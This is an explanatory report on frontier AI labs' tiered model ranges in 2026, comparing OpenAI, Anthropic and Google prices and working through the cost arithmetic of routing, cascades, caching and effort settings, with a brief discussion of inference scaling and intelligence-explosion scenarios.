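# Will frontier AI labs converge on tiered model ranges, and what would that mean for AI scaling?

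## What exactly is being predicted?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each company offers a range of models, from small, fast and cheap to large, slow and expensive, and each level of size, ability and price is a tier. Users can often also set how long a model works on a question before it answers, and some products choose the model and the working time for them. Many people in the industry expect every leading company to end up with such a range and to match the computing power it uses to the difficulty of each task. A bolder forecast adds that AI will then improve mainly through how companies use computing power when people use the models, and that no runaway "singularity" will follow.

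### Tokens, training and use

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It calculates which token probably comes next using its weights, billions of numbers that the company fixes when it trains the model. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the weights, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains.

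Training compute is the computation a company spends to build a model. It pays this once and spreads the cost over all later use. Inference compute is the computation it spends each time someone runs the finished model. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rough formula for the two together, which simplifies to this if one leaves out the extra training that follows the main run:

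total compute ≈ N × D + d × N × I

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text, d the number of answers the model gives over its lifetime, and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, Ord assumes a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With those figures, answering takes more total computing than training after ten billion answers.

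Because N appears in both halves of the formula, a bigger model costs more to train and more to run each time someone uses it. A company with many users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more text than it would if it paid only for training. Companies moved this way after demand surged in 2023, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Meta, for instance, increased training compute between two generations of its Llama models but kept the size at 70 billion weights. Companies can also get a capable small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs.

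### A spelling fix and a week of programming

One customer might ask a company to correct the spelling in a paragraph, while another asks it for software that would take a programmer a week to write.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an invented price list meant to be typical of September 2026. The small tier costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, and the top tier costs $5 and $30. If the model reads 600 tokens and writes 400 for the spelling fix, the request costs 0.06 cents on the small model and 1.5 cents on the large one. The difference is negligible for one request, but a million requests would cost $600 on the small model and $15,000 on the large one, which probably wouldn't do the job any better.

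The software job goes to an agent, a model that works in many steps, opening files, editing them and running tests. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real programming problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. Most of those tokens were text the model read, because the agent sends it the whole history of the job at every step. Companies give a large discount on this reread text, which they call cached input, but only for the model that has already processed it, so a different model has to process everything again.

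If the job takes 50 million input tokens and one million output tokens, it costs $280 on the top tier and $11.20 on the small one, without the caching discount. That saving is worth nothing if the small model never gets the software to work. The customer cares about the cost per task, which is the total bill for finishing the work, including thinking, retries and checks.

These two jobs can differ not only in tier but also in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not on every model. The thinking takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the customer does not see but pays for as output. Anthropic says the choice of model roughly sets capability and the choice of effort roughly sets thoroughness, so a large model at low effort is like five minutes with an expert, and a middling one at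 high effort is like an afternoon with a good generalist. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting a behavioural signal, so it does not cap spending. *Effort* recommends the low level for simple tasks and the second-highest for jobs of over half an hour with budgets in the millions of tokens.

A router is software that picks a model for a request before any model answers it. Elbakoury and colleagues have it choose the cheapest model that it expects to give an adequate answer. Amazon's cloud business gives its customers a recipe for this in AWS's *Architect tiered model selection for cost-performance optimization*: score each request on features such as its length and the number of constraints in it, then send scores below 0.3 to the cheap model and scores above 0.7 to the expensive one. (Some single models also route tokens between parts of their own network. The customer never sees that, and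 it has no bearing on which tier they pay for.)

A cascade sends each request to a cheap model first and then up one tier at a time as needed, so the system doesn't have to predict the right tier in advance. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) describes the request as stopping at the lowest tier whose output the system accepts. The spelling fix would stop at the lowest tier, while the software job would move up, and its owner would also pay for the failed attempts.

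Within the software job, the lead model may also delegate work to subagents, which are additional model instances that can run on a cheaper tier. For example, a subagent might search the files and report back. Anthropic lists cost control among the reasons to use subagents in its coding tool, although user-defined subagents there run by default on the same model as the conversation that started them.

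### Four claims in one forecast

No single author seems to have stated the whole forecast. It combines the views of several, not all of whom were forecasting. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, predicted in March 2026 that companies would price tokens in tiers from free up to $150 per million, according to eWeek's *Everything Nvidia Just Announced at GTC 2026* (2026). Huang sells the hardware that all those tokens would run on. AWS and Elbakoury and colleagues recommend automatic matching as good practice. Ord works through a future in which most growth in compute goes into use, as one scenario of two. Doubts about a fast singularity come from other writers again, who do not argue from model ranges at all. Put together, the claims are:

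1. Every frontier lab will sell a range of model tiers.
2. Software will match each task to a tier, without the user having to choose.
3. Inference will take most of the compute and bring most of the gains in ability.
4. All this will happen without an intelligence explosion.

In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains its own general-purpose models and sells at least one that ranks at or near the top of public comparisons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clear cases. The definition excludes firms that only route requests to other companies' models. The cutoff below the top few is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters because including more labs makes it easier to find an exception to a prediction about "every" frontier lab.

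"Converge" is even less precise. It could mean that the labs offer the same number of tiers, charge the same prices, or choose between tiers in the same way, for example with a router or a menu. Labs could match in one of these respects and differ in the others. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the word for models becoming similar in ability. They argue that returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that models built on small budgets will approach the best ones. If they are right, labs could have less reason to offer tiers, because few customers will pay for a top tier that is barely better than the bottom one.

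The claim about ranges is the easiest to check. It holds if each frontier lab sells two or more current models of different size and price, and updates the cheaper ones as it updates the best. An old model still sold at a discount should not count. The claim fails if a leading lab drops its small models and sells a single one with an effort setting, or if customers abandon the cheap tiers. Goedecke (2026), in *Just pick the smarter model*, more or less recommends abandoning them, advising customers to use the smartest model they can afford in almost all cases. Convergence in the strict sense would also require the number of tiers, the prices or the methods of choosing between models to become more similar across labs from year to year.

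Labs can offer a range of models without automatically matching each request to one. In the Claude app, Anthropic lets users pick both the model and the effort level from a menu. The matching claim holds if software chooses the model for most requests and users who could turn off automatic selection leave it on. It fails if labs launch routers and then withdraw them, or if customers keep choosing one model for everything. At any given effort setting, OpenAI's reasoning models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This supports the general idea of matching compute to difficulty, but not this claim, because nothing chooses between tiers. The matching also has to be good, and it is hard to judge a task's difficulty from the request. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the tasks that experts had rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over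 an hour.

Automatic matching could become universal while most progress still came from training. A router that sends spelling fixes to a small model reduces inference compute, but that doesn't show where the next model's abilities will come from. The claim about inference therefore needs two separate tests: whether automatic matching becomes universal, and whether most progress comes from inference rather than training.

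The claim about compute holds if labs spend well over half of it on serving customers and that share keeps rising. There is some reason to expect a more even split, because labs can substitute training compute for inference compute and vice versa. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the best split is around even, unless the methods for trading one for the other reach their limits. Growth in inference capacity doesn't by itself show that the share is rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, but the faster growth could come from either a larger share of the chips or more efficient models on the same share.

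A rising bill per task is also weak evidence that gains in ability come from inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the bill might rise. Models may be completing larger jobs, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second means that more inference is producing the ability. The test is to compare an old model with a new one on the same task at the same spending. If the new model's advantage disappears, it came from inference, and if it survives, it came from training or some other improvement to the model. According to Anthropic's guide to effort, Claude Fable 5 at lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at the second-highest setting. That is at most suggestive evidence against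 inference as the explanation, because Anthropic sells the model and a token from a larger model takes more compute.

### Inference for customers and inference inside the lab

"Singularity" is a vague word for a point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* traces its most popular version to I. J. Good's 1965 model of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve itself enters a loop where each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The useful question is whether AI will improve AI faster and faster.

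Heavy spending on inference may still help a lab build better models. Answering customers' questions does not by itself improve the next model, and chips that serve customers are not training anything. But inference includes more than tasks like fixing a customer's spelling mistake. A lab can also use it to run ten thousand copies of its best model to work on the design of the next one.

In-lab inference has at least three uses. A lab can have a model work at great length on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and train the next model on the best solutions. It can also repeat that step in a loop. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built in 2017. The program's network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, and this search played far better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's results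 directly, ran the search again with the improved network, and so on. Within three days the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought it unclear in 2025 whether such a loop would work for language models and listed several ways it might stall. Third, a lab can use models as researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that extra compute could then provide more AI researchers, smarter ones, or more thinking time for each.

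Computation that produces training data is inference, because it runs a finished model, but it is also part of building the next one. If it counts as inference, the claim that inference will dominate could come true because labs had handed their research to AI, which is the situation in which an explosion is most likely. The forecast is coherent only if "inference" in the third claim means inference for customers, and in-lab inference is counted with training. Outsiders will often struggle to apply this rule, because they can see a lab's prices but not how it divides up its own chips.

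What would count against the fourth claim is progress that speeds up repeatedly, where the speeding up comes from research that AI systems did. A single change of pace is not enough. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose by 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. That is a faster rate, but the rise was a straight line, and a new technique is enough to explain it. A run of releases further and further above the line would be a different matter, especially if labs were also giving a growing share of their compute to AI researchers. The claim gains support if AI takes over much of the research and the pace still holds roughly steady. (One index is a fragile basis for either verdict, as its points have no natural unit.)

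Even then, model ranges might have had nothing to do with it. Phil Trammell argues, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could still hold back millions of automated researchers. That difficulty would exist however many models the labs sold.

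## How alike are the frontier labs' model ranges today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three clear frontier labs, all sell a range of models. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each have four current tiers on general sale. The two labs' top tiers have identical prices, as do their bottom tiers. Google sells more models than either, mostly at different prices.

The table shows current models at standard speed, with prices in dollars per million tokens (input first, then output).

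| Price | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| $4 / $20 | | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon |
| $3 / $15 | | | Gemini 4 Neon |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| $1.50 / $7.50 | | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| $1 / $5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | | |
| $0.75 / $3.75 | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) |
| $0.30 / $2.50 | | | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
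| $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | |

OpenAI's figures come from its developer price list and, for Terra and Luna, from its rate card for business customers. Google's come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a token costs 80 times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. A million of the spelling fixes described earlier would cost $20,800 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $260 on GPT-6 Luna.

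Anthropic's 80-fold price spread holds only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold, to $0.50 and $2.50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and the spread narrows to 16-fold. Agents' prompts can easily get that long.

Google's prices span a narrower range, about 13-fold on input and eightfold on output. Its best models cost half as much as its rivals' best, while its cheapest current model costs three times as much as theirs for input and five times as much for output. Until the end of November, a promotion halved the price of Carbon and Argon to $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Sol and Sonnet. They now cost the same as Opus. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January to match Hydrogen's.

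Three labs are weak evidence for a claim about "every" frontier lab. Meta is arguably a frontier lab too. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a September comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored above GPT-6 Astra.

### Paying for speed, and for waiting

All three labs also sell the same model at several speeds. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Anthropic offers the same speedup for the same price increase on its top model, at $16 and $80, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI also sells an even faster mode, Ultrafast, which costs three times the standard rate on the GPT-6.2 models and will cost six times from March 2027. Google charges 1.8 times the standard rate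 for Priority, which seems to be a slightly different product, since TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* describes it as meant for traffic that must not queue.

All three labs charge less if customers can wait. They take half off batch jobs, where customers submit requests in bulk and get the results later. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours, and 40% off if they will wait up to eight. Google has a second half-price option, Flex, for requests that can tolerate delay. OpenAI has a Flex option too but is winding it down.

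Discounts and surcharges blur the tiers. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens both for its best model, Fable 5.2, at normal speed and for its second-best, Opus 5.5, in fast mode. Customers who can wait can get GPT-6.2 Astra in batch for $4 and $20, the ordinary price of Opus 5.5. Across all the options, OpenAI's most expensive tokens cost 1,200 times as much as its cheapest. GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, costs $60 and $300 in Ultrafast, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.05 and $0.25 in Flex. The $300 price exceeds the top of Jensen Huang's March 2026 forecast, which ranged from free to $150. Google does give developers limited free use of its Flash models, and it uses their data to improve its products.

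Customers can match a task to a speed much more easily than to a model size, because they usually know whether an answer can wait until tomorrow but not how capable a model the task needs. The speed and waiting options may therefore spread even if automatic choice between sizes works poorly.

### How the ranges formed

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, according to Token Cost Calculator. That was 60 times as much as Haiku, which cost $0.25 and $1.25, according to a later Anthropic price list.

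When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to hide the choice of model from ChatGPT users. They saw one model name, and software decided which model answered. Developers could still pick a size, and the small versions had names such as "mini". ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 and $4.50, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

In 2026 both companies added a tier on top. Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, to $5 and $25, with Opus 4.5. In June it put Claude Fable 5 above Opus at $10 and $50, which was still less than Opus had cost in 2024. Later that month OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in what it called three model sizes (Willison, 2026): Sol for $5 and $30, Terra for $2.50 and $15, and Luna for $1 and $6. Sol was the flagship for little more than two months, until GPT-6 Astra arrived above it in September at the same $10 and $50 as Fable.

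OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models first, taking 80% off Luna and 20% off Terra on 30 July. In August it cut Sol's price by more than 20%, as Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported, though this was a temporary promotion. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna at half the old prices or less. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described Sol's new price as "Sonnet-class".

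Anthropic's first big cut was to the price of cached input, which it reduced by 75% with Fable 5.1 while keeping Fable 5's list price. Free Press Journal put the saving at about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for jobs done mostly by agents. Anthropic then lowered Opus to $4 and $20 with version 5.5, and Haiku from $1 and $5 to $0.10 and $0.50. In November both companies lowered their top models to $8 and $40.

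The 80-fold spread is therefore only a few months old. This table compares input prices within each range:

| Range | Dearest model | Cheapest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | Opus, $15 | Haiku, $0.25 | 60 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 at launch (June 2026) | Sol, $5 | Luna, $1 | 5 |
| Anthropic, early autumn 2026 | Fable 5.1, $10 | Haiku 4.5, $1 | 10 |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Astra, $10 | Luna, $0.10 | 100 |
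| Both, December 2026 | Astra or Fable, $8 | Luna or Haiku, $0.10 | 80 |

The ratio went from 5 to 100 in three months, so it is hardly settled, and the next round of cuts could easily change it again.

### Similar products or matching prices?

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have matched each other's prices in 2026 to avoid being undercut, rather than because they had built similar models. Both cut their top price from $10 to $8 in the same month. Their bottom prices also ended up the same, at ten cents, although Anthropic's cheapest current model had cost ten times as much as OpenAI's shortly before.

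OpenAI instead attributes its July price cuts to efficiency. It says GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote low-level software, which reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if these two gains multiply, they lower costs by only about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% price cut must come from other improvements, for which OpenAI gives no figures, or from a thinner margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and notes that the cuts came three weeks after launch, whereas companies often wait months.

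Price also doesn't reliably indicate ability. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol, which by then cost $4 and $20, also scored 61. The index doesn't capture every difference in ability, though. On ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills, Astra got 100% and Sol 78.5%.

The labs have clearly converged on the ratio of output price to input price. Anthropic has charged five times as much for output as for input since Claude 3. OpenAI charged eight times as much for GPT-5.3 and six times for GPT-5.6 at launch, and Google charges six times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But every current OpenAI model in the first table and every Gemini 4 model now has Anthropic's ratio of exactly five.

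The fee for storing text in the cache has the same history. Anthropic's 2025 price list already set it at 1.25 times the input price for brief storage. OpenAI adopted the same multiple with GPT-5.6, and Google will start charging it for Neon and Hydrogen in January 2027. All three labs also add 10% when a customer wants the work done in a particular region. These are minor details, but similar costs alone would be unlikely to produce such round, identical numbers. More likely, the labs copy each other so that customers can compare offers, or because customers already have software built for bills in this format.

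Even with the same list prices, the bills differ because rereading cached text costs $0.40 per million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 on Fable 5.2. Suppose the agent in the earlier programming job, with 50 million input tokens and one million output tokens, reads 95% of the input from the cache. Excluding the fee for storing the text, the job costs $79 on Astra and $69.50 on Fable. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which in practice they won't.

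### Where the ranges still differ

The case for convergence is weakest in the middle tiers. Anthropic's second tier costs half as much as its first, while OpenAI's costs a quarter as much. OpenAI has a $1 tier, but Anthropic has no model priced between Sonnet at $2 and Haiku at $0.10.

The labs also disagree about which tier is for ordinary work. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, for most everyday coding and office tasks. In the autumn, however, its *Pricing* page still recommended Sonnet for most production work, even though it also listed Opus 5.5. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 runs on Sol at every effort level from medium to extra high, at $2 and $10. Google treats Hydrogen, at $1.50 and $7.50, as its workhorse, according to *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026).

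The labs don't update all their tiers at the same time either. OpenAI's four current models come from three different releases, with Astra and Sol at version 6.2, Terra at 6.1 and Luna at 6. The first GPT-6 models did not include a Terra. Anthropic released and replaced Fable 5 and Opus 5 without releasing a Haiku 5, and its smallest tier went straight from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. Google has not yet released a Gemini 4 model in the price range of Flash-Lite, which still belongs to Gemini 3.

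Some of this reflects the order in which labs release models. All three have recently launched the strongest model first and the cheaper ones later. Anthropic released Opus 5 about six weeks after Fable 5 and said, as quoted in eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, that it "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5" at half the price. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed Astra within the month, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained them with similar methods. Google released Hydrogen on 12 November and then Neon, and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presents Neon as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

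Model names are a poor guide to how alike the ranges are. "Opus" meant a $15 model in 2024 and means a $4 model now. "Sol" was OpenAI's best model in June and its second-best by September. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 and $180 in April, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*, whereas GPT-6 Pro is ChatGPT's name for GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 and $50. Google has replaced Pro and Flash with the names of chemical elements. Two of these, Carbon and Argon, have the same price and, as Rojas describes them, the same purpose, so Google has fewer tiers than names.

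The cheap tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are recent models that the labs built to be cheap, not old models sold at a discount. At the top of the ranges, the old models now cost more than the new ones. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, while its successor costs $8 and $40. Anthropic's autumn price list still had Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, nearly twice the present price of a much better model.

By the test set out earlier, the claim that every frontier lab will sell a range of models already holds for these three, though they update their small models late, Google latest of all. The stricter claim, that the ranges are becoming the same, holds for how the labs bill customers and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, for the prices of the cheapest and most expensive models. Outsiders can't tell whether the models at those prices are similar in size, because none of the three labs publishes the number of weights.

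### The tier that most customers cannot buy

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Fable 5, the first version for the general public, followed in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model. Fable has strict safeguards, which Mythos lacks in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the two have the same specifications and price, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos 5.

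Mythos is thus a tier defined by permission rather than size. Where the safeguards don't matter, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform almost identically. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. When a Fable user's question triggers the safeguards, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A leading product therefore already routes questions between tiers automatically, though by danger rather than difficulty.

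OpenAI restricts some models in the same way but prices them differently. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, and customers need approval to use it. GPT-6 Rosalind, a version for the life sciences, costs the same as Astra, and its research version costs $15 and $75. Google lists "Cyber Permissive" versions of Carbon and Argon at the ordinary price but leaves them out of its promotions.

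Price lists also lag behind the models that labs have internally. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra for weeks before customers could. In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and expected general release to take some weeks more. Anthropic's customers waited about two months between the Mythos preview and Fable 5. During such periods, a lab's best model has no public price, and the lab's own researchers are among the few people who can use it.

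## When does a cheaper model save money?

A cheaper model saves money when it cuts the token bill by more than its extra mistakes cost. At December 2026 prices, it usually cuts the bill for a single request by a few cents, so in most cases whether it saves money depends on the cost of its mistakes.

### Routing a request

At the list prices given earlier, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, such as a question about a long report, costs $0.16 on GPT-6.2 Astra, split evenly between input and output. The same request costs $0.002 on GPT-6 Luna. These figures leave out the storage fee for caching, which OpenAI applies to long prompts by default. The fee raises both bills but leaves Astra 80 times as expensive.

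Now suppose a router sends 70% of such requests to Luna and the rest to Astra:

average cost = 0.7 × $0.002 + 0.3 × $0.16 ≈ $0.049

That is 69% less than sending everything to Astra. The requests that stay on Astra account for $0.048 of the $0.049, so even a free Luna would hardly lower the bill. The percentage saved can't exceed the percentage of requests that the router sends to a cheaper model. A customer who doesn't trust Luna could send the same 70% to GPT-6.2 Sol and still save a little over half.

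The router will also make mistakes. If 5% of all requests go to Luna and come back wrong when Astra would have got them right, the router loses money once each of those failures costs more than about $2.21, which is the saving of $0.1106 per request divided by 0.05.

Rerunning the failed request on Astra costs only $0.16. People's time is the bigger expense. At $60 an hour, $2.21 buys a little over two minutes, and noticing the error, working out what went wrong and asking again can easily take longer than that. An error that nobody notices may cost far more.

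The same calculation works for a single request. Luna is the better choice if

extra chance of failure × cost of a failure < $0.158

where $0.158 is the difference between the two prices. If a failure costs a minute of someone's time, the customer can accept an extra failure rate of up to 16%. If it costs an hour, the limit is about one request in 380. This is a good argument for Goedecke's advice to use the smartest model one can afford, at least for questions that a person asks and whose answers a person relies on. A firm that sorts a million emails, and loses almost nothing when one lands in the wrong folder, should do the opposite.

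Falling prices strengthen Goedecke's case. In 2024 the same request cost $0.30 on Claude 3 Opus and half a cent on Claude 3 Haiku, so the small model saved nearly twice as much as Luna does now, and people's time has not become cheaper since. The case is weaker for large jobs. The earlier programming job costs $79 on Astra with caching and just under $20 on Sol. Suppose a failure on Sol wastes an hour of a programmer's time at $60 and the customer then has to pay for the Astra run too. Sol is still worth trying if it fails on fewer than about 43% of such jobs, assuming Astra always succeeds.

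This assumes both models use the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may use more reasoning tokens. If Sol needs 14,000 output tokens for the original request instead of 2,000, it costs as much as Astra.

### Trying the cheap model first

For a cascade, let c1 be the cost of the request on the cheap model, v the cost of checking the answer, c2 the cost on the expensive model and q the escalation rate, meaning the share of requests that fail the check and move up. Every request costs c1 + v, and a share q of them also cost c2. The cascade beats sending everything to the expensive model when

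c1 + v + q × c2 < c2, or equivalently q < 1 − (c1 + v) / c2

If checking the answer is free, trying Luna before Astra saves money as long as Luna fails less than about 99% of the time (1 − 0.002/0.16). Running a program's existing tests is a nearly free check.

If the check costs $0.05, which pays for three seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, the limit falls to 67.5%. If someone needs ten seconds to judge the answer, the check alone costs more than using Astra, and the cascade loses money at any escalation rate.

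A model can do the checking instead, but a good checker is expensive too. If Astra reads the question and Luna's answer and writes a 100-token verdict, the check costs $0.10. The limit is then around 40%, depending on how much of the question Astra can reread from its cache when it has to answer. A cheaper checker would probably let more wrong answers through, and each of those costs as much as a router's mistake. With a free check and 30% of requests moving up, the cascade costs $0.05 per request, practically the same as the router. If 5% of requests get a wrong answer that passes the check, the break-even cost of a failure is also about the same, at $2.20.

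The choice between a router and a cascade depends on whether it is easier to predict from the question which model can handle it or to judge the answer afterward. Judging is easier for code with tests, but for legal advice it may be as hard as giving the advice. Cascades also make users with the hardest questions wait for two models.

### Switching in the middle of a conversation

A customer who changes models partway through a conversation loses the discount on cached input, at least at first.

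Suppose a conversation on Astra has reached 100,000 tokens and the next few steps look easy. Astra can reread the conversation for $0.04. Sol has to process it from the start, and OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to write it to Sol's cache, so the switch costs $0.25 before Sol has answered anything. If each step produces 1,000 output tokens, those add $0.04 on Astra and $0.01 on Sol. A step on Astra therefore costs $0.08. The first step on Sol costs $0.26, and each later one costs $0.02 because Sol then has its own cache. For n steps, ignoring the growth of the conversation, the totals are

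Astra: $0.08 × n

Sol: $0.26 + $0.02 × (n − 1)

Switching from Astra to Sol breaks even at four steps. A customer who switches for only one or two easy steps loses money, even though Sol's list price is a quarter of Astra's.

The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs of models:

| Switch at 100,000 tokens | Each step if the customer stays | First step after switching | Each later step | Steps to break even |
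|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra to Sol | $0.08 | $0.26 | $0.02 | 4 |
| Astra to Luna | $0.08 | $0.013 | $0.0015 | Saves at once |
| Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.52 | $0.04 | 24 |
| Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.26 | $0.02 | 6 |
| Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.013 | $0.0015 | Saves at once |

Moving from Fable to Opus takes so long to pay off because Anthropic charges the same $0.20 per million tokens for cached text on both, so the customer saves only on output. The last row holds only up to 100,000 tokens, because Haiku's price rises fivefold beyond that. At 120,000 tokens, moving a single step from Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model, to Haiku, its cheapest, raises the cost of that step from $0.064 to $0.078.

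*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) gives a shorter rule that ignores output: running one turn on a weaker model saves money only if its input price is below the stronger model's price for cached text. Kumar assumed that cached text costs a tenth of the input price, so the weaker model's input price had to be less than a tenth of the stronger model's. Cached text now costs a twentieth of the input price on Astra and a fortieth on Fable. These deeper caching discounts have made it harder to save money by moving single turns to a middle-tier model.

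Ignoring caching also makes many published savings look too good. Kumar recalculated the cost of 600 published runs of coding agents, all using open-weight models, and found that 98.6% of the input could come from the cache. Pricing every token at the full rate overstated the cost about sevenfold, or 2.4 times if caching works only 75% as well as it ideally could. Several studies of routing for agents ignore caching, so their savings, which run as high as 72%, are hard to accept as reported.

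Staying with the same model can also cost more than switching. In tests of *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for agents that call software tools, keeping the current model whenever it would probably answer correctly cost 7.3% more than choosing a model at every turn, with similar accuracy. An expensive model with a cache can still cost more than a cheap one without. Choosing only at the first turn cost 19.2% less than choosing at every turn, but the answers were 5.7 percentage points less accurate. A good router therefore has to track what each model has cached, including models that last answered several turns ago, as *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) does.

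Caches also expire. OpenAI guarantees them for 30 minutes by default, so the best time to change models may be after a longer break. If Astra's cache has expired, the next step on Astra costs $1.04, four times as much as on Sol. The formula in *SCX Router* (2026) weights the price of the conversation's history by the chance that the cache is still usable. With that weighting, switching to Sol saves money even for a single step if the chance that Astra's cache has survived is below about 81%.

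Customers who want to spend less without switching the conversation to another model have two other options. On GPT-6 models, they can lower the reasoning effort partway through a conversation and keep the cache. They can also give a subagent on a cheaper model only the text it needs, so that the lead model rereads a short summary on later turns. By Kumar's rule, this saves money if the number of remaining turns exceeds the cheaper model's input price divided by the lead model's cached price. With Astra as the lead model, that threshold is a quarter of a turn for Luna and five turns for Sol. In Kumar's calculations, though, summaries by a cheap model saved no more than cutting the text short, because most of what the agents read came in pieces of a few hundred tokens. Kumar did not measure which method kept more useful information.

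### Why labs sell a range at all

The textbook explanation comes from the economists Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen, who in 1978 studied a monopolist whose customers value quality differently. The seller knows this but can't tell which customers value quality more, so it offers several qualities at several prices and lets each customer choose.

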